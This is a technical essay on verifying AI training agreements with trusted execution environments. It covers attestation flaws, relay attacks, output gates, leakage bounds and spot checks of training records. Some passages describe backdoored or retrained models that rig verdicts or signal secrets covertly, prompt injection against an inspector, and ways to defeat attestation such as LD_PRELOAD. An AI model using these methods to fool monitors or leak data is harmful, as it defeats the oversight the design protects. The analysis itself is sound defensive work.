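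The chips must then calculate the verdict without putting the data back together, which is a form of multi-party computation. They can add split numbers separately, but they must exchange messages to multiply two of them, and running a language model constantly requires such multiplications. FuseFSS runs language models this way, but it relies on both servers following the protocol. A hostile chip could alter its half and change the verdict, so the risk of forgery with such a system would be 19%. Keeping the risk at 1% requires a more demanding protocol that detects cheating.

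Splitting the data between two chips would be practical for comparing file hashes with a prohibited list. Inspection software that reads documents with a large AI model would probably have to give both chips all the data.

### When two makers fail together

The 1% figure assumes that the two makers' risks are independent, which is doubtful for two American companies. Suppose half of each maker's 10% risk comes from one event that would affect both, such as an order from the US government. The chance that a hostile party controls both is then about 5.3%. If all the risk were shared, that chance would be 10%, and the second chip would add no protection against forgery.

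The makers also share suppliers and weaknesses. Harack and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, so the same factory may make both processors. Hygon's first processors used a design licensed from AMD, so a mistake in it could appear in both companies' products. Attacks using memory interposers have worked against both Intel and AMD processors.

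GPUs create an even more direct link. If an Intel machine and an AMD machine both run the inspector's AI model on Nvidia GPUs, someone who controls Nvidia's chips could falsify the model's answers on both. With a 10% risk for each of the three companies, a forger needs either Nvidia or both processor makers:

P(forged verdict) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109

Using two processor makers would hardly help in that case. The parties would need AI chips from different makers as well.

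### Pairing an American chip with a Chinese one

An AMD machine and a Hygon machine would be less exposed to pressure from a single government. But rivals would not give both makers the same 10% risk. Suppose the developer is Chinese and the inspecting party is American. Each side might assume that the other government fully controls its own country's maker, and that there is a 10% chance it has also compromised the other maker. With those assumptions, the risks look like this:

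| What the party fears | AMD alone | AMD and Hygon, both read everything | AMD and Hygon, split data |
|---|---|---|---|
| American side: a forged "compliant" | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chinese side: a forged "violation" | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| American side: exposed secret tests | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Chinese side: exposed training records | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The Hygon chip protects the Chinese developer from a false accusation, which may be what persuades the developer to take part at all, but it does not make a "compliant" verdict any more credible to the Americans. If both chips read everything, this protection also requires the Americans to let a Chinese chip read their secret tests.

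The 100% figures depend on a hostile chip being able to send out what it has read. At a jointly guarded site, the parties can install both machines together, record their keys and allow only the verdict to leave. A false certificate from the maker would then help little, and any data read through a hidden backdoor would still have to get past the perimeter. For an inspector that includes a large AI model, this perimeter is a more realistic way to protect the secrets than splitting the data.

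## What does a valid attestation leave unproved?

Suppose both parties trust the chip and its maker's keys, and the firmware has no known flaws. The chip signs a report containing the inspector's measurement and a fresh nonce, and both parties verify the signature. They then know that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain hash. To conclude that the agreed inspector read the training records, they also need to know that the hash covers everything that affects the program's behaviour, that it matches source code they have reviewed, and that the machine that signed the report is the one receiving their data.

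### Settings and files outside the measurement

WhatsApp's Private Processing is a well-documented example of an incomplete measurement. It summarises users' messages with AI inside AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs, so that not even WhatsApp's owner, Meta, can read them. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Six consultants spent 12 person-weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and machines, and considered what Meta's own staff could do. They found 28 problems, eight of high severity (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*).

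Four of the high-severity problems let an attacker pass the attestation check while defeating its purpose. The table is based on Trail of Bits' later account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

| What the check missed | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables, which are settings that the machine loaded after the measurement | Make the machine load malicious code at start-up | Accept only safe characters and reject dangerous settings |
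| ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system | Invent a device that can read and write protected memory | Check the tables during start-up, so that tampering changes the measurement |
| The true firmware version | Use old, vulnerable firmware that claims to be newer | Compare the claim with AMD's signed certificate |
| The age of the report | Break into one TEE once, then reuse its report and connection keys indefinitely | Include a random number from the user's app in each report |

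The environment variables would be an easy way to compromise an inspection. One standard Linux variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load a specified file of code before its own libraries. A developer that ran the server could use it to load code that copies the secret tests or changes every "violation" to "compliant". The inspector's files would be unchanged, so the measurement would still match.

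Hess and colleagues also found that Meta's AI servers did not verify the attestation of their Nvidia GPUs. The same omission in an inspection would leave the parties with no evidence about the chip that runs the AI model. Meta has since described a fix in its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026). The virtual machine now compares the GPU's measurements with Nvidia's reference values and shuts down if they differ.

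Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight less serious ones. It only partly fixed two of the high-severity problems. Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features if the implementation is rigorous, but expects other companies to repeat these mistakes.

An AI model is too large to load at launch with the measured files, so the software has to extend the measurement step by step. Meta's system does this with a chain of checks:

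measurement = Hash(firmware, kernel, start-up settings, initial file system)

initial file system → contains Hash(main file system)

main file system → contains the program that checks applications and models

If someone alters the main file system, its hash no longer matches the expected hash and start-up fails. If they also alter the expected hash, the measurement changes. The parties to an inspection could put the hash of the inspector's AI model into the same chain.

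They would have to define that hash carefully. Gloria Z warns that a poor definition can give two different models the same hash without any weakness in the hash function. For example, software that joins files together without marking where each one ends cannot tell these two pairs apart:

Hash("AB" followed by "C") = Hash("A" followed by "BC")

Hess and colleagues found a related flaw at Meta, where the hashes of private files did not preserve the file structure. The parties should therefore include each file's name and length in the hash. They should also hash the model in the form that will run, because compressing its numbers later could change its behaviour.

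Even a complete launch measurement does not cover what happens after launch. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the kernel of a running virtual machine can replace programs or change their settings. The developer supplies the files that the inspector opens, so it could hide an attack in a malformed log, which the inspector would open only after the chip had signed its report. The virtual machine should therefore contain as little software as possible, with no remote login or tools for installing programs. The parties should also use deliberately damaged files to test the code that reads the records.

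### From reviewed source code to the measured file

People review source code, but the chip measures the machine code that a compiler makes from it. A reproducible build connects the two, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The parties fix the version of the compiler, every library and every build script by its hash. They also remove any differences between computers that would change the file, such as folder names and the order in which the compiler processes files.

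Large AI services rarely meet this standard. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system image in Google's 2026 pilot, and Hess and colleagues found that Meta's images could not be rebuilt from public sources either. Trail of Bits recommended publishing as much source code as possible in the meantime. Services commonly use a trusted builder instead, such as GitHub Actions, which compiles the code and signs a statement of which source it used. That might satisfy a domestic regulator, but rival states would have to trust another company.

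A reproducible build can still contain a backdoor. The computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in 1984 how a doctored compiler can insert malicious code that appears nowhere in the source. If both parties used that compiler, they would get the same infected file and the hashes would match. They can reduce this risk by building the compiler itself with a second, unrelated compiler and checking that the results agree.

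Both parties can confirm that they have the same file of weights for the AI model inside the inspector, but they cannot review those weights as they would source code. Whoever trained the model could have taught it to answer "compliant" when a certain phrase appears, so neither party should choose the model alone.

Companies with millions of users can't ask each user to review the code, so some rely on a transparency log. This is a public list of the hashes of every release, and its operator may add entries but not change or remove them. The user's app refuses to connect to a server whose software's hash is not in the log. A company could still release a malicious version, but it would have to log that version's hash, which would leave a public record for researchers to investigate.

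Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs Meta's log. Meta makes its programs available to eligible researchers and keeps its models and system prompts private, logging only their hashes. It may withhold a program that contains an undisclosed security fix, typically for up to 90 days, so the program can be in use before researchers see it. Many transparency logs arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the ones below it. This lets outsiders check that the operator has not removed or changed an entry. Cloudflare keeps a simpler log for Meta, so users depend more on Cloudflare's honesty.

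A log would add little to a single inspection if both parties had approved one measurement. It would help more over several years, because the inspector will need security patches and someone may later question an old verdict. The log would show which version produced each verdict. The parties would also need a list of versions they no longer accept. Meta publishes such a list every three hours, and each copy expires after a day.

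### When the report and the data go to different machines

A party can receive a valid report from the genuine inspector and still send its secrets somewhere else. Most systems send both the report and the secrets over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. In the handshake that opens a TLS connection, the two computers agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds a report from the chip. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

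Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led two studies of this problem in 2026. Both used ProVerif, a program that searches a precise description of a protocol for possible attacks. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined protocols that send the attestation report in place of the server's usual certificate. The report identifies the software but not the server, so someone who controls the network can divert the connection to any TEE that runs the same software. If an attacker has compromised one such TEE anywhere, every connection of this kind is at risk.

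A developer could therefore divert the inspecting party to a second copy of the inspection software, running on a server with a memory interposer. The parties could prevent this by accepting reports only from chips they have registered together. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for each machine, and Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised servers in its transparency log. In an inspection, both parties would have to vouch for the machine, since neither would trust the other to do it alone.

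The second study concerned relay attacks, in which an attacker passes the inspecting party's nonce to the genuine inspector and presents the resulting report as its own. A public key in the report blocks the simplest version of this attack, but not an attacker who has the matching private key. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) report that none of the seven methods tested for binding a report to a connection during the handshake prevented relay attacks. Four methods used a single value: the nonce that TLS already sends, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values.

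Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, says the flaw arises because the chip signs the report before the two computers have created the key that will encrypt their data, so the report cannot cover that key. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software that uses a different method.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious this is. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing and note that the flaw's severity score of 7.5 out of 10 is higher than those of Fabricked and BadRAM. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, accept the finding, which affected their own product, Cocos AI, but add that an attacker must first extract the connection's private key from the TEE. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) similarly argues that an attacker who only forwards encrypted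 traffic to the approved machine learns nothing, because the keys and the readable data stay inside.

The relay attack therefore lets an attacker with a leaked private key impersonate the inspector from another computer, but it does not give access to a sound TEE whose report covers the public key. Predictable random numbers can expose the private key even without a probe. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 chips, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. The inspection session set out at the beginning also depends on the private key remaining secret, because it puts a nonce and a public key into the report.

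The problem affected several products. Cocos AI acknowledged it in February 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation, and the designers of a proposed standard withdrew it the next day. Privasys archived its version in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. At that time, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable. Meta's October white paper still describes a handshake in which the report covers a nonce and a public key.

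Trail of Bits had not found the relay attack in its audit, and Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit did not use formal methods such as ProVerif. The parties to an inspection should therefore commission both a conventional audit and a formal analysis. Conventional testing is still necessary because some of the worst flaws published in the following months were simple mistakes. Cocos AI's checking software could accept an AMD report whose nonce and key field was empty, and Contrast's rules failed to detect some substituted software images.

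### The proposed repair

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on attested connections called SEAT. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. The group's document list, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, shows that by autumn 2026 it had adopted only a paper on use cases and security goals. Competing designs for attestation during and after the handshake were still individual proposals.

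Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, propose attesting after the handshake. The two computers then share secret keys, from which each can calculate the same value E. The report includes:

binding value = Hash(public key, E)

An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the inspecting party and the inspector, each with a different E. The inspector's report therefore fails the inspecting party's check, even if the attacker has stolen the inspector's private key. The November 2026 version of the proposal also forbids sending application data until attestation is complete.

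This works only if the inspector never signs a report for a value that someone else supplies. The proposal lists further conditions that the protocol cannot enforce. The software must generate its identity key inside the TEE and never release it, and the measurement must cover the code that handles the connection. The parties would have to confirm all of this when they review the source.

Van Lare recommends attesting each TEE before giving it a secret from which it sets up the connection. He argues that an impostor running identical software would never receive the secret because it could not attest. This holds if the impostor is an ordinary computer, but a genuine TEE that an attacker has compromised, the case that worried Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, would pass attestation and receive the secret. An inspection therefore needs a list of approved chips as well as an attestation report tied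 to the connection.

### Test code that the developer may not read

So far the inspecting party's secret tests have been data, such as passages from the prohibited dataset. A program open to both sides compares them with the training records. But the inspecting party may also want to hide its method, because a developer that knew which statistical traces it looked for could remove them from the records. The developer, however, would be reckless to let an unknown program read those records. The Google pilot dealt with this by limiting hidden code to functions from an agreed list.

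Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Confidential Attestation*, propose a more thorough check. A small public program runs in the enclave and examines the hidden program before letting it start. One of their examples is a drug company that searches a hospital's patient records for trial candidates without revealing its algorithm. In an AI inspection, the method would work like this:

1. Both parties review the public checking program and verify its attestation.
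2. The inspecting party compiles its hidden test with a special compiler, which adds a safety check before each sensitive operation, such as writing to memory or sending data out.
3. It sends the compiled test to the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The checking program follows every path that the test could take and confirms that the safety checks are in place. If one is missing, it rejects the test.
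5. The developer's records enter the enclave and the test runs.

The checking program examines the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Most of the hard work happens outside the enclave, so the checking program needs only about 2,000 lines of code. The agreed policy can stop the test from writing data outside its permitted area, jumping to unapproved code or rewriting itself, and it can limit some side channels. The safety checks slowed programs by about 20% on average, or about 10% without the side-channel protection.

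Liu and colleagues tested the system on small programs for tasks such as credit scoring and genetic analysis, in SGX enclaves with about 96 megabytes of usable memory. The software around a large language model is far bigger, and much of the model's computation runs on a GPU, so the method would need much more development before it could cover a whole AI inspector. It could be practical sooner for a small statistical test that runs beside the model.

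The policy restricts where the developer's data can go but does not make the test fair. A hidden program that always returned "violation" would obey every rule in the policy. Hiding only a prompt for the AI model, instead of executable code, would be safer for the enclave, but the prompt could still contain an instruction to report a violation whenever the developer's name appears.

The parties could make such rigging harder with decoys. The inspecting party would publish a hash of its hidden tests, and the developer would then submit several sets of invented, compliant records along with the real ones. If the decoys also produced a "violation", the session would be void. This check would miss a test triggered by a detail found only in the real records. The inspecting party could therefore agree to reveal its tests after a few years, once they were no longer useful, so that the developer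 could check them against the published hash and look for rigging.

### A genuine program can judge badly

Even if the parties close all these gaps, they prove only that the agreed program ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this limit. A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's answers for harmful or false content. The paper's system runs one inside an AWS Nitro Enclave and gives users a signed report that the guardrail checked a particular answer.

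In tests of the proof, users could detect every attempt to modify the guardrail's code, the report or the answer, and the enclave increased response times by 34% on average. The guardrail itself was much less reliable: on a set of real chat messages, it caught only 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. The language model that made its judgements also ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. Inspection software built that way would send the training records out of the enclave.

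Similar error rates would make an inspection almost meaningless. The guardrail wrongly flagged 11% of safe messages. Suppose that an inspector with the same error rates reads 10,000 passages from the training records of a compliant developer:

10,000 × 0.11 = 1,100 flags

If 10 of the 10,000 passages came from the prohibited dataset, the expected number would be:

10 × 0.54 + 9,990 × 0.11 ≈ 1,104 flags

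Nobody could use these totals to tell the two developers apart, even with a perfect attestation. The calculation is for a guardrail on chat messages rather than an inspector of training records, but it shows why the parties must agree on acceptable error rates as well as on a measurement. They could plant known violations in invented records, run the inspector on those records inside the TEE, and have the chip sign the resulting score.

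A good score would still not show how the inspector handles prompt injection and other deliberate deception. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer can get around an open-source guardrail and still present a valid proof that the guardrail ran. The score should therefore also cover passages from the prohibited dataset that a skilled team has tried to disguise, after several weeks of practice on its own copy of the inspector.

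## How much can leak through the verdict?

A fixed output filter like the one Rinberg proposes can limit how much the inspector reveals, even if the inspector judges badly or someone has tampered with its AI model. This filter, or output gate, should be the only part of the program that can use the outgoing connection. It compares the model's answer with the list of permitted verdicts and sends a fixed message for the one that matches, or "undetermined" if none does.

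Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a regulator that wants to know whether a company stores passwords unencrypted. A model reads the company's code and database but can answer only "yes" or "no". They suggest running the output check in a separate TEE, which would help if an attacker took over the machine that runs the model.

### Counting the possible outputs

Information theory limits the leak whatever the model does. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If a run can end in n different ways and the parties allow k runs, then

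maximum leak = k × log₂(n) bits

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program with n possible answers can leak at most log₂(n) bits in a single run. Over k runs there are at most nᵏ different sequences of answers, so the total leak is at most k × log₂(n) bits. An inspector with three possible verdicts can therefore leak at most log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, per run.

The number n has to include every difference the recipient can notice. If the inspector sometimes crashes and the recipient can tell, the crash is a fourth verdict and the limit rises to 2 bits. Capitalization counts too. A model that could choose upper or lower case for each of the nine letters in "compliant" could hide nine bits in the word.

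The time of arrival can matter far more than the wording. Suppose the verdict may arrive at any second within an hour, and the recipient can tell the seconds apart:

log₂(3 × 3,600) ≈ 13.4 bits

The gate should therefore hold every verdict until a time the parties fixed in advance. If the model has not finished by then, the gate should send "undetermined".

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype close to the running example. A language model reads a private collection of files and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A hard-coded filter blocks any other output and converts the answer to lower case. When Rowstron tried six simple questions on his own code, the answers took between 16 and 126 seconds, so the timing depended on the question and the files. He suggests returning every answer after the same fixed time, such as 20 minutes,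 but did not build this. At that pace, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours.

The prototype also sends both sides an encrypted log of the model's reasoning, which only the owner of the files can decrypt. The outsider can still see the log's length. If that length could take any of a million values, it could leak up to another 20 bits, so the software would have to pad every log to the same size.

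### Average leaks and lucky guesses

An honest verdict usually reveals much less than the maximum. Suppose the inspecting party believes there is a 1% chance of a violation, and the inspector answers yes or no. The expected leak is

−0.01 × log₂(0.01) − 0.99 × log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits

This is about a twelfth of the one-bit limit, because the inspecting party already expected the answer to be "compliant". The limit still matters because a dishonest question can leak the full bit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a password. If the password is a random 64-bit string, a wrong guess reveals almost nothing, and the expected leak is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. If the person guessing thinks there is a 50% chance of being right, the same program leaks a full bit.

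Averages can also hide a rare but complete disclosure. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) warns that the average number of bits is a poor measure when an adversary sees only one or a few outputs. In the 1% example, the rare "violation" carries about 6.6 bits. If a secret setting has a million equally likely values and the software checks whether it equals 483,201, a "yes" reveals the setting completely.

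The limit controls how often such luck can occur. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) explains that the same logarithm applies if one measures the adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try. An output with n possible values can multiply that chance by at most n. One yes/no answer can therefore raise the chance of guessing the setting from one in a million to at most two in a million.

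### How questions add up

Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities. If an inspecting party could choose its questions freely, it could first ask whether the secret setting is above 500,000, then halve the remaining range with each question. It would know the exact value after 20 answers, even though each answer stayed within the one-bit limit.

Rowstron therefore proposes a budget of about 40 questions per session. With four possible answers to each question, a session can leak at most 80 bits, which he considers too few to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. Four sessions, however, could leak 320 bits. Many trade secrets are also much smaller than a key, and revealing whether a developer uses a particular training technique takes only one bit. An inspector that issued one of three verdicts every week could leak up to 82 bits in a year.

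The parties therefore need to restrict both the content and the number of questions. Under the signed plan in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, questions outside the agreed scope never run. In the running example, every secret test must be a passage from the prohibited dataset, which leaves little room for questions about the developer's settings.

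A useful inspection may still need many questions. Rowstron tested his prototype on the published code of 21 computer science papers. A second model, working for the outsider, broke five broad questions into simpler ones, such as whether the code did what the paper described. Each paper took between 23 and 54 simple questions, so the longest audit could have leaked up to 108 bits. Running both models inside the TEE and releasing only the final verdict would limit the leak to 1.58 bits, however many questions the models exchanged.

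Rowstron's figures cover only what the outsider learns. For these tests he emulated the TEE and sent the code to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ran elsewhere, so the model's provider received far more than 80 bits.

Verdicts can also reveal the inspecting party's secrets to the developer. Suppose the prohibited dataset has a million passages, one of which is the telltale. If the developer could submit invented records and see the result, it could put half of the dataset into them and learn which half contained the telltale. Repeating this on the remaining half each time would identify the passage in twenty rounds. Both repeated appeals and the decoy records that guard against rigged tests would give the developer this opportunity. The parties should count both against the budget, and ordinary code should reject any decoy that contains a passage from the prohibited dataset.

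### Making the budget hold

The AI model should retain nothing between inspections, but the system still has to count how many questions the parties have used. Rowstron uses ordinary code for this. The owner of the files signs a ticket that sets the maximum number of questions and how many times the model may consult the files per question (50, for example). The program enforces both limits and deletes all its data when the session ends.

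An operator could defeat a question counter saved on disk by copying the disk before the first question, letting the program answer 40 questions, then restoring the old copy and starting again. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *MammothDP* that a TEE does not by itself prevent such a rollback. They limit the number of times the program runs, whereas an earlier defence limited only the number of results it released, so an operator could repeat the computation and learn from how long it took. Inspection software should likewise record a question as used before it starts working on the answer.

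*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) protects the record of past use by storing it together with the key that decrypts the data. A ledger program allows each approved processing step to access the data once. Restarting the ledger erases both the record and the key, so the data become unreadable. The drawback is that a power failure has the same effect.

A one-off inspection doesn't need a ledger if the inspector creates a new key pair for each session and stores nothing on disk. The developer and the inspecting party then have to release their own keys again before a second run, and either can refuse. Monitoring that stores encrypted records for months and reuses one key needs a ledger or an equivalent.

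A public log would help both sides confirm that no extra runs took place. Each entry could contain the date, the inspector's measurement, a hash of the secret tests and the verdict. To make later changes detectable, Rowstron's prototype links its records in a chain:

new hash = Hash(previous hash, question, answer)

The log is an output, so its contents need the same control as the verdict. If an AI model wrote even a short description for each entry, it could put secrets there and bypass the gate. Rowstron's private log contains every question and goes to the owner of the files, which would expose the secret tests in an inspection. His model also fetches files from the owner's server while it works, so the owner can see which files each question leads to. An inspector should therefore load all the encrypted records before it applies any test.

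### What models disclose without a gate

Running a model in a TEE does not stop secrets from appearing in its answers, as Duddu and He showed in tests with a private document. Their September 2026 paper also covers two other tasks, in which models named the categories that several private collections had in common and answered questions from a private database.

The attackers knew which details were sensitive. In one method, they tried several disguises, such as pretending to be a developer fixing a fault. In another, they put 24 or more examples of the desired behaviour before the query. The table gives the share of answers that disclosed sensitive details word for word, across three models.

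| Task | No defences | Both defences | Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 57–100% | 1% | 0.6–5.3 points |
| Categories shared by collections | 49–100% | 2–4% | 2.1–4.7 points |
| Answers from a database | 79–100% | 0–3% | 2.4–4.5 points |

The two defences were the resistance training and the checking model from the document test. In resistance training, an algorithm pushes the model's internal activity towards disclosing a secret, and the model learns to withhold it anyway.

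Neither defence was enough alone. Some queries were requests to describe or spell out a secret instead of stating it. In the database task, training raised one model's word-for-word disclosures under such queries from 61% to 89%, and the checking model then reduced them to 5%. But in the task with shared categories, the checking model missed a quarter of one model's leaks. Duddu and He describe their figures as a lower bound, because they counted only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive, such as names, places and dates. That tool would probably not mark an unusual training method as sensitive.

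These percentages do not apply to an inspector that can only choose from a fixed list of verdicts, because it cannot output a sentence from the records. With a gate, the parties could also leave out both defences and keep the model's full accuracy. However, the attacks show how easily a hostile input can steer a model. An input that can make a model print a secret could probably also make it choose "violation" or "compliant" according to that secret. A checking model could not detect this by reading the verdict, because the word "violation" looks the same whether or not the input manipulated it.

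The limits on leakage also become much looser when the parties want more than a verdict. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit for data when evaluators need measurements of a model's internal computations. One 32-bit number can carry about 20 times as much information as a choice between three verdicts.

### False alarms as signals

An inspecting party that wants to know whether the developer uses a certain training technique could supply a model that returns "violation" whenever the records mention that technique. The developer might get the verdict overturned on appeal, but the inspecting party would already have its answer.

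In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can send such signals. Their system runs a language model in a TEE to certify facts about people's private data, such as how much a shopper knows about electronics. They retrained a model with about 7 billion parameters so that its answers would reveal something else about the shopper. When the model could answer 0 or 1 and the answer did not have to be plausible, it revealed the shopper's gender 97–100% of the time and whether the shopper had bought a certain toy 85–95% of the time.

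Signalling was much harder when the answer had to be believable. The model had to give a score from 0 to 100 within 5 points of the honest score, and it hid the signal in the last digit. The signal gave the correct gender 55–65% of the time and the correct toy 45–55% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Breckenridge and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence of privacy, because better attacks may exist and leaks add up over repeated use. For example, if each answer were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of 25 answers would be right about 85% of the time.

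An inspector with a biased model would resemble the easier case, since its gate checks the verdict's form but not its truth. A false "violation" against a clearly compliant developer would at least attract attention, because the developer would know it was false, but a false verdict on borderline records would be harder to detect. An agreement could discourage signalling by requiring the replacement of any model that raised more than a set number of false alarms, though each false alarm might already have revealed some information.

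Breckenridge and colleagues think the most reliable approach is to remove information that the model doesn't need, because a model cannot signal what it never sees. For a rule about training data, the agreed software could delete hardware settings and learning rates before the model reads the logs. The software should do this inside the TEE, since a developer that edited its own records could delete evidence of a violation.

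The parties could also require a majority vote among several models. For example, five auditing companies in five countries could each supply one, and the gate would release "violation" only if at least three models reported a violation. If each model had an independent 10% chance of being biased in the same way, the chance that three or more were biased would be about 0.9%. Models trained on similar data or built from the same base model would not be independent, so the protection could be much weaker.

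Even two biased models out of five could send a faint signal. If an honest model wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time, independently of the others, five honest models would produce a false majority about 0.1% of the time. If two biased models always voted "violation" when they saw the secret technique, a false majority would need only one mistake from the other three, and the rate would rise to about 14%. The gate should also keep the individual votes secret, because five yes/no votes can carry up to five bits.

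### When a side channel is open

The limit covers only what passes through the gate, not what leaks through side channels. A side channel leaking one bit per second during a 100-hour inspection would reveal 360,000 bits, compared with 1.58 for the verdict. Some known side channels leak much more, such as the one used in the attack on Intel TDX that reconstructs most of the text a model reads.

Kirschte and colleagues show that running time alone can reveal what a strict guarantee on the output is meant to hide. Their software uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's record has very little effect on the published result. With the setting they chose, an observer who accepts a false alarm rate of 0.2% should detect a given record only about 0.22% of the time from the result, but could detect it 29% of the time by timing the computation. They used tiny datasets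 in a deliberately simple demonstration, so the figure would be different for a large inspection. Adding such noise to the verdict would not suit an inspection, because the inspector may have to report a single prohibited file, which the noise would tend to hide.

Holding back the verdict until a fixed time hides the running time from a distant recipient, but not from an operator who can see when the processor stops working. To hide it from the operator too, the inspector would have to do the same amount of work whatever it found, as Duddu and He's models do by always generating the same number of tokens. The size of the data is harder to hide, because a larger dataset normally takes longer to process. Kirschte and colleagues reject padding to a fixed size in their setting, where an attacker can choose a larger dataset. The parties to an inspection can instead agree on a maximum size, refuse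 anything larger and pad anything smaller up to it, but every inspection would then take as long as the largest one.

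## Does the inspector see true and complete data?

Even on a flawless host, the inspector can return a false "compliant" if the developer gives it edited or partial records. A developer that trained a model on a prohibited dataset could delete that dataset from the file list and edit the logs to match. It could also do the prohibited training in a separate run and withhold that run's records.

Edited records are untrue, while records that omit a run may be true but are incomplete. Commitments and repeated calculations can do a lot to establish that records are true. To establish that they are complete, one must show that no unrecorded run exists, and Harack and colleagues note that claims of nonexistence are much harder to support. One genuine log of training on the prohibited dataset is enough for a "violation" verdict, but a "compliant" verdict may require complete records, depending on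 the rule.

### Fixing the records while the training runs

The developer has to publish a commitment to its records during training, before anyone knows which parts the inspector will check. If it waited until the day of the inspection, it could edit the records first.

A Merkle tree makes this manageable. If a training run has four segments whose records have the hashes h₁ to h₄, the inspecting party receives one value:

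root = Hash(Hash(h₁, h₂), Hash(h₃, h₄))

To show later that segment 3 was part of the run, the developer supplies its records along with h₄ and Hash(h₁, h₂). The inspector recalculates the root and compares it with the published one. This is called an inclusion proof, and for a run with 10,000 segments it needs only 14 extra hashes.

One check of the training records could go like this:

1. The developer commits to its code, settings and datasets. Both parties contribute to a random number that determines the model's starting weights.
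2. The developer trains the model in 10,000 segments. Equipment that both parties have examined hashes each segment's data and the model's state at its start and end, and sends the inspecting party a new root every day.
3. After the run, the inspecting party picks 300 segments at random.
4. The developer encrypts the records of those segments to the inspector and adds the inclusion proofs.
5. The inspector checks the proofs, repeats the training in each chosen segment, and compares the result with the committed end state.
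6. The inspector searches the data for the prohibited passages and releases its verdict.

The edited log would fail at the fifth step, because the data left in it would not produce the same weights. The joint random number stops the developer from starting with a model it had already trained on the prohibited dataset. The inspector should also confirm that each segment starts from the state in which the previous one ended, which only requires comparing hashes. The last state has to match the model the developer uses, or the developer could prove the training history of a decoy model.

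In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya treats a missing record, or one that does not match its hash, as an outright failure by the developer. If repeating a calculation gives a different result, the mismatch calls for an investigation, because a technical fault could also have caused it. Harack and colleagues were unsure in 2025 whether leading AI hardware could reproduce training exactly. If the parties have to accept approximate matches, a small amount of prohibited data might not change the result enough to fail the check.

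### How much a random sample can show

If a share p of the segments have false records and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking a random sample of records is a good way to detect widespread falsification but a poor way to detect a single false record. If 1% of records are false, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time, and Cankaya points out that the number of checks needed does not grow with the amount of computing under inspection. But if the developer used the prohibited dataset in only one of 10,000 segments, 300 checks would find it only 3% of the time.

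Shorter segments mean each check takes less computation, but the developer has to store the model's state more often. The table's figures are for a model with a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, and leave out other data needed to resume training.

| Segments in the run | Share of the training that 300 checks repeat | Storage for the saved states |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 2 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 3% | 20 petabytes |
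| 100,000 | 0.3% | 200 petabytes |

### Certificates issued while the model is made

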